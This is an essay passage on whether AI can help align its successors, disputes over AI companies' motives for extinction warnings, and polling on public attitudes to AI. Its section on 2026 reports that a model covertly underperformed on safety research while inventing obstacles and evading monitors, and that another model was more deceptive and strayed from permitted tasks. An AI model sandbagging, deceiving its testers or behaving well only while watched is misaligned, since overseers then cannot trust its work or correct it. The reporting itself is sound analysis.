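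The companies also expect AI to do much of the alignment work, which was the purpose of OpenAI's automated researcher. *The Checklist*, a plan for AI safety that uses Anthropic's scale of safety levels, describes a future in which models are broadly superhuman and need extremely strong safeguards. If adequate safeguards exist by then, according to the plan, it will probably be only because of an earlier surge of safety research done with AI's help. Amodei adds that well-made systems are likely to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly. On this view, each generation of models helps people align the next, slightly better one, so nobody has to align a superintelligence directly.

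This is a much better argument than simple optimism, but there are at least three objections to it.

Engineers learn from failures they can see and survive. After a plane crash, investigators can work out the cause and engineers can change the design. A model that knew it was being tested, and behaved well until it no longer had to, would give its developers no failures to investigate, and the first one they saw might be one they could not recover from. Anthropic acknowledged that the worst scenarios might look like the best until late.

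People who hand alignment research to an AI system also need to trust its work. A flawed argument that the next model is safe can look just like a good one, so it is harder to notice than a program crash. If the system is even slightly misaligned, it may pass the fault on to the next model. OpenAI hoped to deal with this by having AI systems check one another, which helps as long as the checkers do not share the fault.

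Finally, the same models speed up the research that makes AI more capable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that at today's speed it would take ten years to make superintelligence safe and eight to build it. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, safety takes one year and building superintelligence takes about ten months. The gap shrinks from two years to about ten weeks, but superintelligence still arrives first. For the defense to work, AI has to help safety research more than it helps everything else, or companies have to give safety research a larger share of their resources, as OpenAI promised to do with its 20 percent.

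### The record of 2026

Some AI companies hope that AI will do the safety research, but OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on such research without saying so. Staff saw the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16 percent when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior.

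The drop coincided with ethical doubts in the model. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right for the model to refuse many of them openly. So the model was not necessarily hostile to safety, and it might do better on research it approved of. But a laboratory that relied on it would have received poor work and believed it was good. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier, weaker model, had shown almost no gap, the opposite of what people should expect if better models simply make better assistants. In the companies' favor, OpenAI found the problem through ordinary experiments and published it, though it did not find the exact cause.

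GPT-6.1 Astra is a more encouraging case. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, explained in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company shelved the planned October release because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. In this case, at least, OpenAI made release conditional on alignment. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it seems to have solved the problem quickly, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it removed the cause or only the symptoms its tests could detect.

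People inside the companies disagree about what such episodes mean. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. According to the report, both companies have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, in line with the engineering view, and others think training should stop.

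A condition on release does little about this last worry, because companies can use a model internally to write code and do research long before they sell it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. To protect people from an uncontrollable model, a condition would have to cover training and internal use as well. Amodei's proposed limits on how fast AI may improve AI come closer to doing this than any rule about products.

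### How outsiders rate the plans

The most recent outside assessments came within two days of Amodei's November essay, and they were skeptical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called its opening the "operational excellence theory of alignment", the idea that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. He complained that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. That is a fair criticism of the opening, which lists the choices that matter but gives little reason to think that good choices would be enough. Careful work makes bridges safe because engineers already understand why bridges fall down, but people disagree about whether anyone understands superintelligence that well.

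*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the response of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to Amodei's essay. The group commended him for writing up his thoughts and called the essay a step in the right direction. But it did not think developers were "just a year or two away" from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even allowing for the companies' "nebulous" plans to use AI to speed up safety research. It thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

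That estimate changes the policy because, as Lifland points out, the American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown his group wants. A slowdown that long would probably require an agreement with China, so the group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, the group would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

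"Many years" and Amodei's "year or two" are both judgments, and no one can reliably measure how much alignment research remains. Amodei's plan works only if the problem is nearly solved or AI helps a great deal with solving it, and GPT-6 Astra's safety research is evidence against AI helping that much. But the AI Futures Project's plan would still make sense even if alignment turned out to be easier than the group expects, provided that China could be persuaded to wait too, though it would delay the benefits by some years.

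## Sincere warning or strategy: the dispute over motives

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of ignoring the "civilizational stakes" of its work (Chivers, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Four days later, Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and several commentators responded that this was marketing or something worse.

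Critics say the warnings advertise the product's power, draw attention away from harm AI is already doing, and invite rules that shut out competitors. They often combine these three accusations, but each needs its own evidence. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rejects all three, separates them clearly in his October essay *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026).

| Accusation | What would support it | What would undermine it |
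|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Investors and customers pay more to companies that warn | Buyers back away; companies also publicize faults that no buyer would want |
| Distraction | Executives bring up extinction when asked about present harms; work on those harms drops when warnings increase | Concern about both kinds of harm grows together |
| Shutting out competitors | Companies ask for duties that they already meet and small rivals can't afford | Companies ask to exempt small rivals, or oppose safety rules that do |

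### The critics' case

Seventeen days after Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology" in January 2026, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* calls the essay a "pitch deck" as well as a warning. It argues that telling investors no technology has ever mattered more gives them a reason to buy, that Anthropic's claim to be the responsible developer sets it apart from its rivals, and that the threat from China makes the investment feel patriotic. It also argues that Amodei's remedies, such as transparency laws and progressive taxes, are too modest for someone who thinks AI might destabilize civilization within a year or two. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, likewise treats extinction warnings as a way to advertise the technology's power.

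The seventeen days are weak evidence, because investors usually take longer to negotiate such a large deal. Amodei may have known that the money was coming, but in that case the essay probably didn't attract it. A more useful question is whether companies need warnings to raise money at all. Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out, and in that time Jensen Huang told *The New Yorker* that he had never once worried about the technology.

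Some warnings are more useful as advertising than others. When Anthropic describes a model that could disrupt the financial sector, a bank's security team may well want to buy it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's stress tests of alignment, said in September that the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10 percent and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. It is hard to see the commercial appeal of those statements.

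The complaint about modest remedies also conflicts with another part of the New Republic article, which explains that if one company stopped, its employees would leave, its valuation would collapse and China would continue. The article therefore calls the situation "more structurally tragic" than hypocrisy. A person in that position could sincerely fear the technology and still propose only what seemed possible. Amodei later asked for much more. In September, Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, still found his proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was holding back its models. Holding back models was a fair test, and Anthropic partly met it in November by deciding to delay its next model.

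In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) argues that whatever tech executives believe, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid the harms we already know about. She finds the timing suspicious, because the executives spoke up just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, puts more blame on the press. He thinks its obsession with doomsday hides the collapse of the agencies that should protect the public.

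OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and Coxon had just resigned, which explains the timing more simply. If the executives hoped to distract people from data centers, the November ballot measures showed that they failed. But Lennard is right that the subject is convenient. Executives would usually rather discuss superintelligence than their companies' wastewater, and reporters have limited time to interview them.

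The technology writer Brian Merchant focuses more on who profits from the story than on who believes it. Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, recalls that the computer scientist John McCarthy admitted in 1973 that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" while "trying to get money for a summer study". An earlier, drier proposal had failed. Merchant argues that stories about AI have helped raise money ever since, and that the current one puts Anthropic and OpenAI in position to profit most. That would follow if governments decided that only the companies warning about superintelligence knew enough to manage it.

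McCarthy's admission shows that people can choose a name to win funding. But it is weak evidence about the quality of the research, just as attracting investors is weak evidence about whether a warning is sound. Merchant also thought that the extinction story was sidelining Trump's vision of American dominance. The White House Accord followed five days later, using Trump's name for AI and putting no limit on its speed.

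The accusation about competitors has supporters on the right as well as the left. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues from a libertarian position that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that concentrate the industry and make it less transparent. There is some evidence that the companies want to shape the rules in their own favor. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law.

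But overriding state laws mostly frees companies from regulation, which is different from using regulation against rivals. The record on state bills better fits the aim of avoiding regulation. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A company that wanted to burden its larger competitors or discourage startups from growing might have welcomed that bill. The accusation of using regulation against rivals is more plausible for the testing rules that Amodei proposed in 2026, since Anthropic already does much of what they would require.

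### Researchers with nothing to sell

Alexander's main reply is that AI experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Seventy-two percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

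The numbers depend somewhat on the wording. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered one version of the extinction question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Depending on the version, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). Alexander does not say which version his figure comes from, so "over half" may reflect the wording as well as growing concern.

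Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized how the survey framed the question and raised the survey's connections to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace answers such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Only 15 percent of the researchers her team contacted in 2023 took part, but the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. She also found that the median was still 5 percent among people who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to smarter-than-human machines.

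That last result matters most here, because people who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to be promoting it. But they might have picked up the idea from the news, and Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry itself imposed the extinction story on everyone else. The timing counts against this argument, because Grace's first survey, done in 2016 when OpenAI was new and Anthropic did not exist, found the same median probability of an extremely bad outcome as her 2023 survey.

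So the companies did not make up the concern. But a chief executive can still exploit a fear that other people hold honestly, and a survey of academics can't show whether one is doing so. The survey is also weak evidence about the size of the danger. Grace herself sees little reason to think such forecasts are highly reliable.

Alexander also points to people who gave up money to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander also writes that Hinton was not affiliated with a major AI company, but this was true only after Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. People who give up money to issue a warning are probably sincere, while executives whose companies became more valuable after their warnings can't offer the same evidence of sincerity.

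The critic David Karpf, in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), accepts that the insiders believe what they say and that "this isn't just marketing hype". But he sees no reason for others to believe them, because almost everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, which has its own shared ideas about superintelligence. Agreement within one community does count for less than agreement among strangers. The objection has much less force against Grace's respondents, because only 10.3 percent of them reported a particular interest in the subject.

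### What the leaders said before they had companies

In October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, about the dangers of superintelligence. The transcript runs to 62 pages. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI organizations could cooperate on safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a lawyer, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Alexander quotes Hedley, who recalled in *The New Yorker* that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

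This rules out the crudest version of the charge that the warnings are advertising, since Amodei can't have invented the danger to sell a product that did not yet exist. It also makes his 2026 proposals look less opportunistic, because he was already worried about a race in 2017. But people who have held a belief for years still choose when to express it, how strongly, and to whom.

In December 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* that Altman and Amodei both sounded more optimistic as their companies grew. He quotes Altman, who said in June 2015, while helping to found OpenAI, that AI would probably destroy the world but that people would build "great companies" first. By November 2023 Altman was saying, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." Lovely thinks the likely reason for the shift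 is pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, though he allows that the two men's views may have changed.

Lovely cites this pattern as evidence against the conspiracy theory, because executives who profited from fear should have spread more of it. But the pattern also weakens the argument from early sincerity. If business pressure could make Altman and Amodei talk less about extinction in 2024, it could also make them talk more about it in 2026.

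Executives' private statements would be better evidence of their motives. An executive who exaggerates for effect should sound calmer in private, but the few reports we have describe the opposite. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express fear in private. An employee at a leading AI company told Lovely that, in very private conversations, the concern was usually "quite a genuine" one. These accounts agree, but they come from only two people, one of them anonymous.

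### Is fear good for business?

Lovely also looked at what the rest of the industry was saying. In late 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. Of their current leaders, only Musk had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. According to a book by the reporter Cade Metz, Zuckerberg had urged Musk in 2014 to tone down the warnings so that lawmakers would not think companies like Facebook were going to do harm.

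This is strong evidence against a plot by the technology industry as a whole. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose interests differ from those of a company that sells chips or advertising. Zhou (2026) observed in *U.S. "AI Doomsday* that by autumn 2026 the dispute partly followed those interests, with AI developers calling for a slowdown and hardware companies rejecting the talk of danger. But Satya Nadella, who in 2023 was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", also came to support pacing. He may have shifted because Microsoft's interests had changed or because he was persuaded by changes in the technology.

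Anyone who dismisses warnings about AI because the speaker might profit has to dismiss reassurances for the same reason. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, found that industry insiders and political groups, who benefit if AI stays unregulated, were promoting the claim that AI safety is a "psyop". He acknowledges that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings too.

Finally, Alexander argues that these corporate plots would be "incredibly dumb". He has a point, since warnings can frighten customers and bring in regulators. Lennard noted that AI stocks fell during the September warnings. Yet Anthropic's valuation more than doubled in the months after Amodei's January essay, so the warnings can't have hurt the company very badly. If Amodei believes his own "Race to the Top" argument, he has both a business reason and a moral reason to talk about safety.

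### Barkett's third explanation

Barkett thinks AI companies say what they do because of their situation, whatever their leaders believe. Amodei criticizes leaders who talk like prophets and then makes enormous predictions himself, but Barkett says this "is not evidence of bad faith". A company building frontier AI has huge sums at stake, few rules to follow and a suspicious public, so it has to explain why anyone should trust it with the job. Its chief executive, whether honest or cynical, will tend to answer that the technology is coming, that it matters immensely, and that careful people should build it.

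This would explain why reading the essays more closely has not settled the dispute over motives. To test the explanation, Barkett suggests studying Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and following companies over time. Researchers could also follow individuals. If he is right, a new chief executive with different beliefs should soon sound like the old one, and people who leave should start to sound different. Hinton and Coxon spoke more bluntly after leaving, but they may have left because they already disagreed.

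Barkett wrote that futures in which AI develops at a different pace "simply do not appear" in the 2024 essays, and he attributed this to the companies' position. The best test of that theory so far came in 2026, when Amodei proposed such a future while still running Anthropic. Barkett could reply that Amodei still presents the companies as humanity's stewards, or that more dangerous models had changed Anthropic's position. Those replies may be reasonable, but if both are available, it is hard to think of an essay that would count against the theory. A weaker version, in which a company's situation makes some messages more likely than others, is easier to believe and fits the pressures Lovely describes.

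### Making policy without knowing the motive

A sincere argument can lead to a plan that suits AI companies. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, would prefer a global pause on AI. If that fails, he wants safety-minded companies to be as far ahead as possible, spend their lead on alignment research, and release superintelligence at the last moment before a less careful rival overtakes them. He rejects the view that such companies should stop on their own and raise the alarm. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) that this plan is "functionally" the same as an openly domineering one. In both, people who consider themselves the good guys build powerful AI as fast as they can.

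The plans differ in whether the leading companies actually stop and use their lead for safety. Because outsiders can observe this and a law could require it, it is a better subject for policy than a chief executive's character.

Motives still affect how strongly a warning counts as evidence. Suppose an official starts with a 5 percent estimate of catastrophe, which was the researchers' median in 2023. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that a company is 80 percent likely to issue a warning if the danger is real and 20 percent likely if it is not. The warning should then raise the official's estimate to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.19), or about 17 percent. If the company is 80 percent likely to issue the warning either way, because warnings are good for business, the estimate should stay at 5 percent, which is still high for a danger of this size.

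Officials can also write rules that work whether or not the companies mean what they say. An independent body can check the claims, using examiners whom the companies neither choose nor pay directly. The rules can exempt small developers until their models become dangerous. Officials can require a company that proposes a rule to disclose what it would cost the company and its competitors, in line with Barkett's demand that companies present their commercial interests as interests. These conditions would remove most of the advantage for a company that hoped to use safety against its rivals, with little loss to a sincere one. Legislators can also guard against distraction by giving the agencies that deal with discrimination, fraud and pollution their own budgets and deadlines.

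## What the public came to believe, and what moved it

Americans think worse of AI than they did before ChatGPT. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked a panel of randomly recruited adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that concerned respondents outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021. By June 2026, the ratio was more than five to one, with 52 percent concerned and 9 percent excited.

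In Pew's surveys, the concerned share rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, and was 50 percent in June 2025. Like the surveys of local officials from the same period, these surveys can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings. But they show no noticeable fall in concern after the abundance essays of 2024.

Two other repeated questions show a second, later decline in attitudes toward AI. In April 2025, 44 percent of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) put the figure at 55 percent in March 2026. In its annual survey with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had cooled toward AI after two years of improving attitudes. Semafor reported that the share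 who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent to nearly 40 percent in a year.

Some survey results changed little. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found mixed views and trends similar to those in its 2022 survey. Support for regulation has remained high. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 79 percent of respondents wanted AI that makes important decisions about people to pass a government test before use, compared with 81 percent in March 2024. Fox News reported in January 2026 that 63 percent of voters doubted the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had barely changed since 2023.

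Most people had already wanted regulation for at least two years when companies asked for it in 2026, so the companies' essays had little room to increase support.

### How the wording changes the numbers

In most polls, more Americans are negative than positive about AI, but the size of the gap varies widely. Examples from 2026 include the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, a YouGov poll, and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

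| Pollster and date | What it asked about | Negative | Positive | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| YouGov, March | Effects on society | 47% | 16% | 27% |
| Annenberg, February–March | Effects on the country over ten years | 42% | 17% | 32% |
| Quinnipiac, March | Harm or good in daily life | 55% | 34% | None |
| ABC, *Washington Post* and Ipsos, October | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | None |

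When people aren't offered a middle answer, the negative share is somewhat higher and the positive share is two to nearly five times as high. The questions differ in other ways too, but many people in the middle seem to lean mildly in favor of AI and say so only when they have to choose. Pew's five-to-one ratio is accurate for people with a definite feeling, but it makes the whole country sound more hostile to AI than it is. In the ABC poll, people split almost evenly on whether AI was good or bad for them personally.

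Roser compared five surveys of random samples and found more negative than positive answers in every one. He left out polls of people who sign up to answer surveys online, because these can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3 percent when it asked its random panel the same question.

Wording matters even more for extinction. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival", and 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned. Two weeks later, 33 percent said in the ABC poll that the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction. The results are compatible because people can be concerned about something that probably won't happen, and Quinnipiac asked only about what AI "could potentially" do. The 38 percent who were *very*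 concerned are probably more comparable to ABC's 33 percent.

Comparing different polls can suggest a trend that isn't there. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) cites a March 2025 YouGov poll in which 37 percent were concerned that AI could end the human race. That figure and Quinnipiac's 73 percent don't show that the fear doubled in 18 months, because the two pollsters asked different questions.

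People's answers also depend on the alternatives they are offered. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters by a group that advocates AI safety rules, asked about banning local data centers. Support for the ban was 57 percent when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, but 38 percent when the alternative was data centers whose AI had to meet safety standards. Across eight questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. An advocate on either side could mislead people by quoting one accurate figure from the poll without the others.

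The polls differ on which generation is more worried. In the ABC poll, 65 percent of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those 40 and older. The AI Policy Institute found that concern rose with age, from 41 percent of voters under 35 to 73 percent of those 65 and over. The institute's respondents had signed up for online panels, and it asked about excitement and concern, while ABC asked whether AI was good or bad for society. Either the sample or the question could explain the difference.

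### Before and after the September essay

On September 12, 2026, Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and polls on the danger of AI came out within days. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, "in the wake of warnings from industry figures". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared the same day and may describe the same poll. Two days later, in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) took a Politico poll as a sign that most Americans believed what AI leaders told them.

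To show that the leaders had persuaded anyone, a pollster would need answers to the same question from before September 12. The closest available comparison is between two polls about the speed of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share who said so in February at 63 percent. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) puts it at 64 percent in late September, based on a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago.

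Even that comparison is imperfect, because Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16 percent did. Of those who gave a view, 75 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 65 percent in the AP-NORC poll. Opinion therefore either stayed about the same or softened between February and September, depending on whether one counts the unsure. There is no sign in these figures that it hardened after the essay. In May, 71 percent had told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too fast.

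The parties may, however, have moved apart. In a YouGov poll at the end of May, 66 percent of Republicans and 71 percent of Democrats said AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, the figures were 54 percent for Republicans and 76 percent for Democrats. Trump had attacked the case for pacing ten days before AP-NORC started interviewing, and Republicans may have followed him. But two pollsters with different samples can easily differ by several points, and Democrats were already somewhat more concerned than Republicans in Pew's June survey.

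CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on September 18 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. This is almost exactly Amodei's position, but he probably isn't the reason the public holds it. In June, before he had taken that position, likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful AI by 66 percent to 21.

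*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that people in the US and elsewhere rarely searched for "AI extinction", even after the 2023 pause letter, the Bletchley summit and the extinction statement, which hundreds of experts signed. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Charts of search interest usually show each week relative to the highest one, so a large peak in 2025 can make smaller ones in 2023 look close to zero. People can also change their minds without searching for anything. Still, the pattern suggests that reports of the suicides did more to interest people in regulation than the extinction statement did.

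### Other reasons to dislike AI

Quinnipiac's "more harm than good" figure rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, but many things besides company essays could have changed people's minds in that time.

Worry about jobs is the most obvious possible cause. TechSpot reported that in the same March poll, 30 percent of employed people feared AI would make their own job obsolete, up from 21 percent a year earlier. The companies may still have had some influence, because executives, including Amodei, had been predicting large job losses. A worker might have got the idea from them, from a laid-off colleague, or from watching a model do part of the work.

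Public opposition to data centers is easier to separate from the companies' visions of the future, because people can object to a data center's local effects without knowing about those visions. Quinnipiac found that 65 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center in their community. They mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026).

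The effect of using AI on public opinion is harder to explain. In YouGov's March poll, 62 percent of people who had seen AI used but never used it themselves expected it to be bad for society, and 4 percent expected it to be mostly good. But Quinnipiac found that views worsened while use rose, the opposite of what would be expected if using AI made people like it. Perhaps people who already liked AI were the first to use it, and those who started later did so because an employer or a school expected them to.

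The effects of incidents are even harder to separate from those of warnings. Amodei's September essay was partly about July's attack on Hugging Face. A person who became frightened in September could have been reacting to the attack, to Amodei's account of it, or to the news coverage of both. To isolate the effect of a company statement, a pollster would need to ask a new random sample the same question every day, and the statement would have to come in a week with no other relevant events. There doesn't seem to be a published poll of this kind, so the best evidence on persuasion comes from experiments.

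### Do extinction headlines crowd out other worries?

Critics have argued that talk of extinction displaced concern about the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this was true of ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

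Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. The first read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks; the second read five about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation; the third read five about its benefits; and the fourth read nothing. The researchers took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

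Everyone then judged whether AI could cause each of several outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with people who read none.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12, not significant |
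| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The headlines had a modest effect. A five-point scale has four steps from bottom to top, so a rise of 0.28 is 7 percent of the distance. The evidence is a little weaker than this result suggests, because in Study 3 the researchers also measured capability on a ten-point scale. A rise of 0.25 on the five-point scale should correspond to about 0.56 on the ten-point scale, but they found a rise of 0.31, which was not significant after correction.

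The researchers corrected their results because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. The critics' best evidence is the borderline result in Study 2. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, and the adjusted probability of seeing a difference that large by chance was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Such a narrow miss is not a good reason to dismiss the result. But in the larger third study, which was partly designed to check the earlier ones, the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

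In Study 1, people who read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. If that is right, alarm about one risk increases alarm about others. Hoes and Gilardi concluded only that they had no consistent evidence that reading about existential risks distracts people from immediate harms. They also found that people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

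This is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed supply of worry, but the critics' claim is broader than what the study tested. Participants could rate several risks highly, whereas legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited space on the front page. In real life, a person who reads five stories about extinction may be reading them instead of five about biased hiring software. The study's main comparison doesn't capture that loss, because it compared the extinction group with people who had read nothing.

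The experiments also tested news coverage, not company statements. They did not vary who gave the warning, so the results can't show whether people would have reacted differently to the same words from Altman or Amodei. Participants answered questions right after reading the headlines, so the effects may have faded by the next day.

### Which warnings make people want to act

People can worry about AI without doing anything about it. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, wanted to know which warnings would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

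Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. This method prevents people from calling everything important. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and were last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

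Trippenbach and colleagues explain this by saying that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and respond best to dangers they can relate to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't test them. It only ranked the messages by preference, which doesn't show how many people any of them would move. It also didn't test whether a message would get people to act, since nobody had to sign or send anything.

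Three messages per theme is also very few. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme, which rose to zero, the middle of the scale, when that message was left out. A badly written message about extinction could have had a similar effect on its theme. The researchers want the public to demand rules on AI and had already argued for talking about everyday harms, so the result suits their strategy. But they also take extinction seriously and would presumably have been glad to find that warning about it persuades people.

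People in the focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to them with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs can therefore win the comparison because it describes a real worry, but still not get people to act politically, for example by going to a town hall.

A survey from the same month seems to contradict the low score for extinction. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 call for a pause, commissioned Bryson Gillette to survey 2,000 American adults. In *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 66 percent called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, level with the top-rated reasons. The two findings are consistent if people accept the argument when asked to judge it but don't feel that it requires them to do anything.

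### A politician's promise of abundance

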